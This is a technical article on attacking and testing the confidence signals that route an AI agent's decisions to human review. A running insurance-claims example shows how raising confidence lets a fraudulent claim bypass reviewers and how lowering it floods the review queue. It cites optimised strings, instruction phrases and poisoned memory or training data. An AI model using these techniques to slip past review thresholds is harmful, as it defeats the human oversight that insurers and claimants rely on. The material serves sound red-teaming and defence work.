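# Attacks on an AI agent's confidence signals, and how to protect its choice of strategy

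## What confidence signals are and how they steer an agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in several steps. It plans, calls software tools, reads what they return and acts on the result. At many of these steps, the system also estimates how likely its own output is to be right. The surrounding software uses this estimate, called a confidence signal, to choose what happens next. Psychologists study a similar process in people, which they call metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies its two parts to language models: monitoring, which judges how well a task is going, and control, which uses that judgement to pick a strategy. Anyone who can tamper with the monitoring can therefore influence which strategy the agent picks, sometimes without changing any of its answers.

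Since September 2026 several companies have offered models whose main output is a signal of this kind. The first was Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presents it as a model that makes decisions for other software to act on. Jev returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice among given options, or a rating on a scale, with confidence scores, and writes no text (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). By October, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI had products of the same type (Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*). Researchers have begun to attack the confidence scores of these "decision models" directly.

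### How a system computes the signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The confidence signals that take the least computation are calculated directly from these probabilities. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer had probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Systems usually use the negative logarithm, −log P(x), because it adds up across tokens; here it is 1.02. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.34, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 1.41, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. Entropy, the expected value of −log P(X), measures how spread out the probabilities are across all possible next tokens, rather than how likely the chosen token was. An even split between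 two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06.

All of these measure uncertainty about wording. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that divides its probability between the two looks unsure, although it has only one answer. Longer outputs also accumulate more negative log probability, whether or not they are wrong. One way around this is to show the model the question and its proposed answer, then read the probability it gives to the token "True". Another is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations.

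A system can measure confidence without using probabilities from the model by running it several times on the same input and counting how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. For free text, a second model can first group the answers by meaning, putting two together when each implies the other, and the system then computes the entropy over the groups. This method suits answers better than actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that identical tool calls may return different results once the environment has changed.

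To get verbal confidence, the system asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a number or a phrase. The numbers tend to be high and round, and they can shift with what the user seems to prefer. Because the model generates them the same way it generates its answer, anything else in its input can also affect them.

Finally, a separate judge or verifier can give an answer, a step or a plan a quality score, which need not be a probability. The scores from a process reward model, which rates each step of a chain of reasoning, can come close to one. One way to make training data for such a model is to run many continuations from an intermediate step and record the share that succeed. Lin and colleagues observe that a model trained on these labels in effect estimates the chance of success from that step. To score a whole chain, a system may multiply the step scores or take the lowest.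 Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that these operations have close counterparts in the methods for combining uncertainty over steps.

| Signal | What the system needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy, perplexity | Output probabilities, which many leading models do not consistently provide | None |
| Probe | Internal activations | Close to none |
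| Agreement between samples | Text output only | One full run per sample |
| Verbal confidence | Text output only | A few tokens |
| Separate judge or verifier | A second model | One further call per answer or step |

### The threshold rule

Whatever its origin, the signal usually takes effect through a comparison with a fixed number. With c for the confidence signal and γ for the threshold, the rule is:

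**accept if c ≥ γ, otherwise defer**

Chow (1970) derived the best value of γ for a simple case. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and deferring costs λ, which is less than a half. Accepting a decision that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p. This is no more than the cost of deferring when p ≥ 1 − λ, so the best γ is 1 − λ. A company for which a mistake costs five times as much as a review has λ = 0.2 and should set γ at 0.80. This assumes that c equals p. If c is wrong, or if someone has changed it, the threshold no longer reflects the company's costs.

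"Defer" covers many actions. A question-answering system may decline to answer, or search for more evidence and try again. A reasoning model may keep thinking when high confidence would have made it stop early. A cascade (a chain of models that starts with a cheap one) calls a stronger model. Oh and colleagues describe coding agents that could return to an earlier version of their work when uncertainty rises after a change, and clinical agents that call in a doctor when uncertain.

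Handing over to a person is already an ordinary product feature. Microsoft's document-reading service attaches a confidence score to each field it extracts, and *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) recommends using these scores to decide what people should check first. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" as one of its standard patterns. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a banking example of the pattern, in which the software approves a transfer when confidence is above 0.9 and defers when it is below 0.5.

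Confidence can also set the weight of another agent's vote, without any threshold. If several agents judge a yes-or-no question independently, the correct way to combine their votes is to weight each one by the logarithm of that agent's odds of being right. An agent that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. A 60% reliable agent that passes as 90% reliable therefore gets more than five times the weight it should. Agents that have read each other's messages are no longer independent, and Lin and colleagues warn that a single confident early error can then turn into an apparent consensus.

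Even when the confidence signal is good, using one threshold for every action is crude because it ignores how hard each mistake is to undo. An agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to e-mail the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to undo.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if, among all outputs with confidence p, a fraction p are right:

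Pr(right | c = p) = p

The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions n_b in its bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A perfect ECE is zero. The value depends somewhat on the number of bins and where their edges lie, so two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same bins.

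Discrimination is a confidence signal's ability to rank right outputs above wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. On a customer-service benchmark for agents, Oh and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69 for three common signals with no attacker present.

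Neither property implies the other. If an agent makes ten decisions, nine right and one wrong, a signal that gives 0.9 to all ten is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because nine tenths of them are right. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the wrong decision the same score as the others. Any threshold either accepts all ten or defers all ten, so none isolates the mistake. A signal that gives 0.6 to the nine right decisions and 0.4 to the wrong one has a poor ECE of 0.4, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 isolates the mistake. A supplier who reports only a low ECE has therefore not shown that the signal can find failures.

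For an agent, calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole task. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time and the signal correctly gives 0.5 for each. Multiplying these gives a 0.25 chance of finishing the task. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 0.5, and if the second step succeeds only when the first fails, the true chance is 0.

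### An agent that handles insurance claims

The running example from here on is an invented insurer whose agent handles 10,000 claims a day. The agent reads each claim and its attachments, decides whether to pay, and assigns a confidence to the decision. If the confidence is at least 0.80, the decision takes effect at once, as it does for 9,000 claims on a normal day. The other 1,000 go to human reviewers, who can handle 1,500 a day.

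The claimant writes much of what the agent reads, which makes two kinds of attack possible. One is a calibration attack, which changes the agent's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose the agent wrongly favours paying a fraudulent claim, with a confidence of 0.70. At that confidence, the claim goes to a reviewer, who may well catch the fraud. If the claimant can word the claim so that confidence rises to 0.85, the agent pays it without review. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) demonstrates this kind of attack on models that read images, for an attacker with access to the models' internals.

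The other kind of attack lowers confidence. The reviewers can handle 500 more claims a day, so they reach capacity if 500 of the 9,000 automatic decisions, about one in eighteen, fall below 0.80. Beyond that, a backlog grows or the reviewers start to rush. The attacker doesn't have to change any decisions to cause this. In tests with a threshold of 0.85, *JevBreak* (2026) found that attacks which failed to change the decision still pushed between 66 and 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below the threshold. At those rates, tampering with about 550 to 760 confidently decided claims a day would use up the reviewers' spare capacity.

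Hu and colleagues studied a very similar system. Their service acts on its own when confidence is 0.8 or higher, and their attacker may control no more than a note attached to an insurance claim. They name the same two goals for the attacker, which are to make a wrong decision take effect and to overload the review queue.

### Honest error and adversarial error

Confidence signals are often wrong even when nobody is attacking them. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it gave a confidence of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Training can cause this kind of error. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that rewards only verifiably correct answers would push even a perfectly calibrated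 model towards overconfidence. Errors that no attacker caused stay much the same across batches of similar inputs, which makes them easier to correct. Islam cut Jev's calibration error by a third by rescaling its scores using just 50 labelled messages.

An adversary causes a different kind of error. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four decision models 1,440 synthetic web-page tasks, each in a clean version and two attacked versions. In the attacked versions, an attacker had added one comment to the page, stating either a false conclusion or a false reading of the page's records. The questions and records stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the comment. On clean pages, the models averaged 91.0% accuracy and an ECE of 2.6%. Average ECE rose to 36.7% with the false conclusions and 36.1% with the false readings. In six of the eight combinations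 of model and attack, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have let through most of the newly wrong decisions. The tasks are artificial, and real pages may be easier or harder to poison.

The test on clean pages did not reveal the problem because ECE is an average over the inputs the tester collected, and an attacker searches for inputs outside that collection. When Hu and colleagues sent Jev identical requests again, 0.17% of its correct decisions flipped, which is the system's ordinary noise. Under their attacks, 46.3% flipped. On a smaller sample, a single attempted edit flipped 13.1% of decisions, and letting the attacker try repeatedly and learn from each response raised this to 43.2%.

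The insurer's case shows how little this can affect an average. Suppose a phrase raises confidence to 0.9 on claims where the agent is right only 40% of the time, and one honest claim in 1,000 contains it by accident. In a test on ordinary claims, the phrase adds at most 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005, to the ECE, which is too little to notice. But a fraudster who has found the phrase puts it in every claim. Recalibrating on ordinary claims would not help either, because the agent's 0.9 confidence is justified on nearly all the other claims that receive it, so the correction would barely change that score.

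## Listing the decisions at risk and writing the threat model

Before testing a system, the tester needs a list of every place where a confidence signal changes what the system does. The threshold for human review is easy to find. Others lie deeper in the software, such as the score that ends a search early or the weight on another agent's vote. For each signal, the tester writes down:

1. what computes it, which may be the model itself, a probe, a second model or an outside service;
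2. what data the computation uses, including retrieved documents and the examples behind the threshold or any recalibration;
3. who can write or change any of that data;
4. which decision the signal controls, and at what value the decision switches;
5. what a wrong decision costs in each direction.

To turn this inventory into a threat model, the team adds the likely attackers, their aims and their means of access. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a group that publishes free security advice for developers, divides threat modeling into four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. The team answers the first question with the inventory and the second by describing the attackers.

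The cost entry should record the worst case as well as the average. Suppose a review costs the insurer $40 and the average mistake costs $200, which justifies its threshold of 0.80. But an attacker chooses which claim to tamper with. For a fraudulent claim for $20,000, λ is 40/20,000, or 0.002, and Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.998.

### Control plane integrity

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, January 2025) calls the property that these attacks break LLM control plane integrity. The term "control plane" is borrowed from networking and here means the software that decides which language models to call, what text to send them and how to combine their answers. The control plane has integrity if adversarial queries cannot subvert those decisions. The paper's main example is a router, which chooses the model that will handle a request before any model has answered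 it.

The formal version starts from the "inference flow", the sequence of model calls that a request sets off. Each call is a pair (i, z), where i is the model and z is the text it receives. The designer then writes a policy P, which equals 1 if the flows over a series of requests are acceptable and 0 if they are not. For a router, the policy might be that the expensive model handles at most a fraction ε of q requests:

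P = 1 if (requests sent to the expensive model) / q ≤ ε, otherwise 0

An attacker succeeds by making P equal 0. In an unconstrained attack, the attacker may submit any requests. In an "input adaptation" attack, the attacker starts from particular requests and must keep the altered requests, or the answers to them, close to the originals.

A control plane attack changes how a system produces its output, whereas ordinary adversarial examples change the output itself. The attack can succeed without changing any answers, in which case a test that only compares answers will miss it. Shafran and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls part of the text in a prompt, which doesn't require breaking into anything. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a framework for assessing risk, also has a category for manipulation of the logic that coordinates a system's tasks, but it assumes that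 the attacker has first compromised the workflow.

A policy that limits totals covers only some attacks. If the insurer treats its reviewers as the expensive model, its policy is that at most 1,500 of 10,000 claims go to them, so ε is 0.15. This detects an overload, but not a fraudster who moves one claim out of the queue, which changes the share of deferred claims from 10% to 9.99%. The insurer therefore also needs a policy that tampering must not move a claim across the threshold. It can check this in a test, where it has both versions of the claim, but not in live use, where it sees only the tampered one.

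### What attackers want and who gains

An uncertainty estimate has no correct value to compare it with. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty should rise with the chance of error, and that an attack works by breaking this relationship. They distinguish attacks that reduce uncertainty, which damage the system's integrity, from attacks that increase it, which damage its availability.

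Someone who raises an agent's confidence usually wants a bad case to pass without further review. A fraudster has this incentive, but so does an honest claimant who wants to be paid this week. The attack can also harm people outside the transaction. Ledda and colleagues describe a tool that counts crowds from video and gives the police an uncertainty estimate with each count. If poor light makes the count too low and an attacker has reduced the stated uncertainty, officers may trust the count and miss a dangerous crowd.

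It is also easier to raise a model's confidence in an existing error than to cause a new one. In tests on image models, Ledda and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at uncertainty changed it more than attacks that also had to produce a wrong answer. Pushing a prediction from the right class to a wrong one first raises uncertainty, so the attacker has to use part of the permitted change to the input to lower it again.

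Lowering an agent's confidence sends good cases to a reviewer or a stronger model. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI has an entry called *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, which includes flooding an agent with minor actions that each need human approval. A rival or an extortionist might do this to slow a service down, and a fraudster might do it to make reviewers rush. OWASP lists the same threat and suggests, among other remedies, adjusting human oversight according to risk, confidence and context. An attacker who can change the agent's confidence could then change the oversight too, so any such adjustment belongs in the inventory.

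Someone who sells second opinions can also profit from an attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn which model or human expert should take each case. One attack in the paper sends cases to any unsuitable expert, and another sends them to an expert the attacker chooses, who might be a partner paid per case.

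The attacker may be an ordinary user who wants the strong, expensive model for less than it costs to buy directly. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. If an application charges 2 cents per question and the strong model costs 5 cents when bought directly, a user who always reaches that model through the application saves 3 cents a question at the application owner's expense. With a cascade, the user reaches the strong model by lowering confidence in the cheap model's answer. With a router, the user raises the score for how hard the question looks, which Shafran and colleagues did by adding a short string of text.

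Scrambling the ranking is harder to notice. Suppose the agent decides 500 of the 10,000 claims wrongly, and 300 of those are among the 1,000 sent to review. The other 200 take effect. If an attacker shuffles the confidence values at random, reviewers still receive 1,000 claims and the average confidence stays the same, but only about 50 of the wrong decisions reach them, and the other 450 take effect. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that such attacks don't require the attacker to know which decisions are right. The likely beneficiary is a saboteur. In MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, a similar campaign leads an organisation to lose confidence in its system and go back to doing the work by hand.

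### Where attackers get in

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that agents are useful because they read unvetted sources, and that this also exposes them to attack. If they are right, a designer can restrict an attacker's points of access but cannot close them all.

Anyone who can submit a case can change the input, but a change to one input normally affects only one decision. A change to retrieved text or stored memory can affect more. In an OWASP example, an attacker fills an AI travel agent's memory with a false pricing rule until the agent books chartered flights as free. Such text can change both the agent's action and its confidence in that action. Lin and colleagues add that running the model several times may not help, because the planted text is present in every run and can make the runs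 agree.

An attacker can tamper with training data long before the attack takes effect. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes changes to examples or their labels that leave a hidden weakness for a later input to trigger. The labelled cases that a team uses to recalibrate confidence or set a threshold deserve the same suspicion, and there are usually far fewer of them. Islam's correction of Jev's scores, for instance, used 50. If an agent keeps learning in use, someone who controls its rewards may also be able to teach it unwarranted confidence, and someone who controls a sensor chooses what it observes.

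Other agents' reports are an entry point in any system that weights votes by stated confidence. An outside provider may also compute the confidence signal, and a compromised or dishonest one can return any number.

The threat model should also record what each attacker knows. Shafran and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows the control plane's algorithm and parameters, from a black-box attacker, who prepares the attack on a similar system and never queries the real one beforehand. Many real attackers know something in between. For example, a claimant can't see the agent's confidence, but can tell that it was above the threshold if payment arrives within minutes, and can guess that it was below if payment is delayed by a week.

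### How good the signal is before any attack

A tester must measure the signal on clean inputs before judging how much an attack damages it. Lin and colleagues did this for whole agent runs, using four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions that require facts from several documents, with a limit of six steps per question. The other two did chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps per task. At every step, the agent estimated the probability that the whole task would succeed.

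Their measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), uses the ordinary ECE formula but counts every step as a separate prediction and compares it with the outcome of the whole run. So a failed run of 40 steps contributes 40 predictions, all with the outcome "failure". They also computed a signed gap, the average stated probability at a step minus the success rate of the runs that reached it. A positive gap means overconfidence.

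| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, when a monitor would most need a warning. A single pooled score can hide this. Qwen2.5-32B had a TC-ECE of 0.125, in which early underconfidence partly offset late overconfidence. Gemini was more accurate on the same questions but had a worse TC-ECE, 0.248. However, Gemini's late-run figure comes from only 13 steps. Both models in the long task were small, so it is still an open question how the strongest current agents behave over long runs.

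Confidence in individual actions was no better at catching the first mistake. In ALFWorld, the first error came between a fifth and a third of the way through a run on average, and both models' average confidence in that action was above 0.84. A threshold of 0.80 would have missed a typical first error. At most a tenth of these runs succeeded.

Llama tended to state a higher chance of success for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Over 416 runs, its stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.293, where chance is 0.5. A simple model that used only the number of steps elapsed scored 0.768. Llama probably ranked runs so poorly because failing runs lasted longest and it grew more confident as they went on.

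Lin and colleagues then tried to repair the signal with isotonic regression, a standard method that replaces each confidence value with a corrected one. The correction can stretch or flatten the scale, but if step A had higher confidence than step B before, A cannot have lower confidence afterwards. Because the signal ranked steps backwards, the best possible correction was a nearly flat curve at about 0.11, the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. TC-ECE fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, which looks almost perfect, but AUROC rose only to 0.498 because nearly every step now had the same score.

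Inverting the confidence scale would have raised Llama's AUROC to 0.707, still below the step counter's. On the same task, it would have lowered Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC from 0.533 to 0.467. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration, but even 200 did not improve the ranking.

A tester should therefore record each signal's clean AUROC in the inventory, measured on the system's own tasks. Oh and colleagues found that token probabilities from the model Kimi-K2.5 had an AUROC slightly below chance on retail tasks but reached 0.65 on telecoms tasks. If a signal's AUROC is already near 0.5, scrambling it does little further damage, but an attacker can still benefit from raising or lowering the signal if a threshold depends on it.

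### The threat model for the claims agent

The insurer's agent computes its confidence from the claim form, photographs, invoices and any outside pages it looks up. Claimants write the forms, garages and doctors write many of the attachments, and strangers may control the pages. Suppose also that the insurer pays an outside firm for each review and uses the firm's verdicts to recalibrate the agent. The main attackers are then:

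| Attacker | Aim | Way in | Claims affected | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Raise confidence | Own claim and attachments | One | The whole payment |
| Honest claimant in a hurry | Raise confidence | Own claim | One | None, unless the decision is wrong |
| Extortionist or rival | Lower confidence | Many false accounts, or a page the agent uses for many claims | More than 500 a day | Backlog or rushed reviews |
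| Review firm | Lower confidence | Verdicts used for recalibration | As many as it can | $40 for each extra review |
| Saboteur at the model's supplier | Scramble the ranking | Training data or a model update | Most claims | Wrong decisions take effect unseen |

The threat model does not list the review firm as a scrambler because a recalibration curve that never decreases cannot reverse the order of claims. The firm can lower the agent's confidence and bring itself more work by marking good decisions as mistakes, but it would need access to the model or its inputs to destroy the ranking.

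If an attacker pushes 600 of the 9,000 automatic decisions below 0.80, reviewers receive 1,600 claims a day, slightly more than they can handle. The backlog grows by 100 claims a day and equals a full day's work after 15 days. If the reviewers try to keep up in the same hours, each claim gets about 6% less attention. Pushing 2,000 claims below the threshold would produce 3,000 deferrals and halve the time for each.

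The fraudster needs to move only one claim, from 0.70 to 0.85. Reviewers then receive 999 claims instead of 1,000, which nobody will notice.

Tests for these two attacks should start at different points of access. A claimant can edit only their own claim, so the test for fraud should start with the form and its attachments. To lower the agent's confidence in 600 claims, an attacker needs either hundreds of submissions or one text that the agent reads for all of them, such as a web page about storm damage in a town. The test for overload should start with shared sources, because a single edit there might be enough.

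## Testing whether confidence can be moved while the answer stays the same

A test that only compares answers will miss a calibration attack. To test for this vulnerability, the tester searches, as an attacker would, for a small change to the input that moves the confidence as far as possible without changing the answer.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose a model chooses among K possible answers and gives each one a probability. Its answer, k, is the option with the highest probability, and that probability, p_k, is its confidence. The attacker starts from an input x and looks for an altered input x̃ that solves this problem:

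**minimise M(x̃), subject to answer(x̃) = answer(x) and ‖x̃ − x‖ < ε**

M measures how far the attacker still is from the goal, and ε limits the size of the change. For an image, ε might cap the change to any pixel, while for text the limit might be a minimum similarity in meaning to the original. A simple search proposes a small change, queries the model, keeps the change if M falls and the answer stays the same, and repeats until it runs out of queries.

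Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv raised the problem in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). Their attack moved right answers closer to the point where the model's answer would change and wrong answers further from it, without causing any new errors. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, built on this and defined four forms:

- An underconfidence attack shrinks the model's lead over its second choice, so M = p_k − max p_j, where j is any other answer.
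- An overconfidence attack pushes the confidence towards 1, so M = 1 − p_k.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each input and moves the confidence up or down to meet it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) can be at most 1 − q/K, where q is the share of answers that are right and K is the number of answer options. In the worst case, every wrong answer has confidence 1, a gap of 1, and every right answer has confidence 1/K, a gap of 1 − 1/K. The ECE is then (1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

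### A worked example

In an example with 100 of the insurer's decisions, each has a confidence of 0.90 and exactly 90 are right, so the ECE is 0. The agent chooses between paying and refusing, so its confidence in its choice cannot fall below 0.50. An attacker then lowers the confidence of the right decisions to 0.50 and raises that of the wrong ones to 0.99. Accuracy is still 90%, but the ECE is now 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.549, just under the ceiling of 0.55. Only the ten wrong decisions now meet the confidence threshold of 0.80 for acceptance.

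| Attack | New confidence | ECE | Accepted at 0.80 | Wrong decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 for all | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Underconfidence | 0.50 for all | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0.99 for all | 0.09 | 100 | 10 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.50 if right, 0.99 if wrong | 0.55 | 10 | 10 |
| Random | Spread evenly from 0.50 to 1 | About 0.17 | About 40 | About 4 |

The overconfidence attack does no harm here, because every decision had already passed the threshold. It would matter for decisions that start below 0.80, such as the fraudulent claim at 0.70. The damage therefore depends on which decisions cross the threshold, which ECE measures only indirectly.

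Maximum miscalibration requires the attacker to know which answers are right. A single attacker probably wouldn't know which of 100 claims by different people are false, but each fraudster knows that their own claim is. A tester with labelled cases can simulate all of these fraudsters at once.

### How few queries it took on image models

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two standard kinds of image classifier, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), on three sets of images: everyday objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), a second set of objects, and German traffic signs. In the main tests, the attacker could see the model's output probabilities but not its internals. These are the results on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-50 was 88.1% accurate and ViT 93.5%:

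| Attack | ResNet-50: median queries | ECE | Average confidence | ViT: median queries | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.916 | – | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 43 | 0.540 | 0.465 | 62 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 0.124 | 0.996 | 511 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 42 | 0.606 | 0.502 | 63 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random | 43 | 0.558 | 0.514 | 70 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

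The overconfidence attack lowered ViT's ECE even though it made the model overconfident. ViT's average confidence was 5.3 percentage points below its accuracy before the attack and 3.9 points above it afterwards, so the gap changed direction but became smaller. The attack lowered ECE in four of the six combinations of model and image set, and a tester who reported only ECE would have recorded those four results as improvements.

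Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 0.90, an attacker needed a median of about 6 queries to lower ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 31 to raise it by the same amount. For ViT, the medians were 9 and 884. The difference was smaller near 0.80, where the insurer's threshold lies. There, ResNet-50 took 4 queries to lower and 7 to raise, and ViT took 6 and 21. Larger versions of both models generally took more queries to attack but did not end up reliably better calibrated.

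Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial examples often missed these attacks. One detector perfectly separated clean CIFAR-100 images from conventionally attacked ones (AUROC of 1), but its AUROC fell to 0.71 against underconfidence attacks and to 0.52, close to chance, against overconfidence attacks. It did better when the attacker used the model's internals to raise confidence, with an AUROC of 0.94.

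An attacker may also prepare the change on one model and use it on another. Underconfidence attacks that the team built on ViT lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.916 to between 0.73 and 0.78. However, the second model's answer may change. When the team averaged the two models' outputs and applied a white-box attack built on ViT, the pair's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, with an ECE of 0.048. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so accuracy must have fallen below 69%. A tester therefore has to check the answer on the system under test, even if the attack preserved it on another model.

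### Attacks on the confidence a language model states

Text can't be changed in tiny increments the way pixel values can, so an attacker has to replace words, misspell them or add new ones. Many language models also don't expose probabilities, which leaves verbal confidence as the signal to attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested such attacks mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller runs on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now several generations old.

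The questions came from medical exams, a set about common misconceptions, and a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The model gave its confidence in one of four ways. It stated it directly, stated it after reasoning step by step, rated each step and had the ratings combined, or answered three times and had the three confidences averaged.

One attack swapped, replaced or removed words in the question, while a similarity check rejected edits that strayed too far from the original. On the two main models, it lowered average confidence by 7.6 points. It lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions. On the two larger models, this attack and one based on typos and synonyms lowered average confidence by about 4 to 7 points.

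On the yes-or-no questions, the attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence much more when the model rated each step than when it stated its confidence directly. Directly stated confidence fell only from 96.1% to 95.1%, while the average from step-by-step ratings fell from 85.5% to 66.9%, enough to drop below a threshold of 80%. The step-by-step ratings were less overconfident before the attack.

The attacker could do more damage by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step on the yes-or-no questions, swapping, replacing or removing words in this prompt lowered its average confidence from 92.4% to 51.8%, but also changed two-thirds of the answers that had been right.

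Another attack left those instructions in place and added a string of 20 words built by a search algorithm. One such string can affect every question. In one combination of questions and method, it lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points and changed every answer that had originally been right. But 20 randomly chosen words about confidence also changed 82% of those right answers, while lowering confidence by only 1.3 points. The paper's percentages fit a sample in which only 11 of 200 answers were originally right, so the string may have changed only 11 right answers. Across all combinations, the optimised strings lowered average confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points on GPT-3.5.

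Finding each of these strings takes about 36,000 to 65,000 model calls, calculated from the paper's formula and settings. An attacker with a copy of an open model can make those calls unseen and then reuse the string indefinitely.

The small average drops in confidence do not show that the signal is sound. Obadinma and Zhu also deleted words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even when most of the question was gone. A threshold on this confidence score can therefore do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

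By contrast, verbal confidence responded strongly to plain instructions. Adding a request for a low score to the question cut GPT-3.5's directly stated confidence by 62.5 points and changed only 15% of its originally correct answers. Adding a claim that the user was totally certain raised the model's step-by-step confidence by 28.3 points, to 97.4%. Raised confidence is the greater worry for the insurer, because claimants write part of what the agent reads. The paper's main attacks only lower confidence, so they do not measure how far an optimised attack could raise it.

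Common defences against malicious prompts did not help much. The team tried four on Llama-3-8B, against a version of the added text that reads more naturally:

- Rewording the prompt with another model often changed the confidence even when there was no attack, and did little to reduce the attack's effect.
- SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes in several copies of a prompt and combines the results, altered the confidence on more than 70% of clean prompts in every setting.
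- A filter for improbable text caught more than half of the successful attacks in only one of nine settings.
- LLM-Guard, a tool that here looked for gibberish, also caught more than half in only one of nine, and caught none in five.

Asking for the confidence in a separate call, without telling the model that it had written the answer, brought little benefit either.

### Separating a change in confidence from a change in the answer

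Some of the drops in confidence reported above may have occurred because the model switched to an answer it was less sure of, not because it became less sure of its original answer. By default, each word-editing attack stopped as soon as the answer changed and recorded the confidence at that point. The attack that swapped, replaced or removed words in the questions changed 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones.

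Obadinma and Zhu isolated the effect on confidence by running the same attack again and rejecting every edit that changed the answer. Average confidence still fell by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 points on GPT-3.5, compared with 10.2 and 5.1 in the original runs, so most of the drop did not depend on changing the answer. GPT-3.5's step-by-step confidence on the yes-or-no questions fell from 84.0% to 65.6% with no change in any answer.

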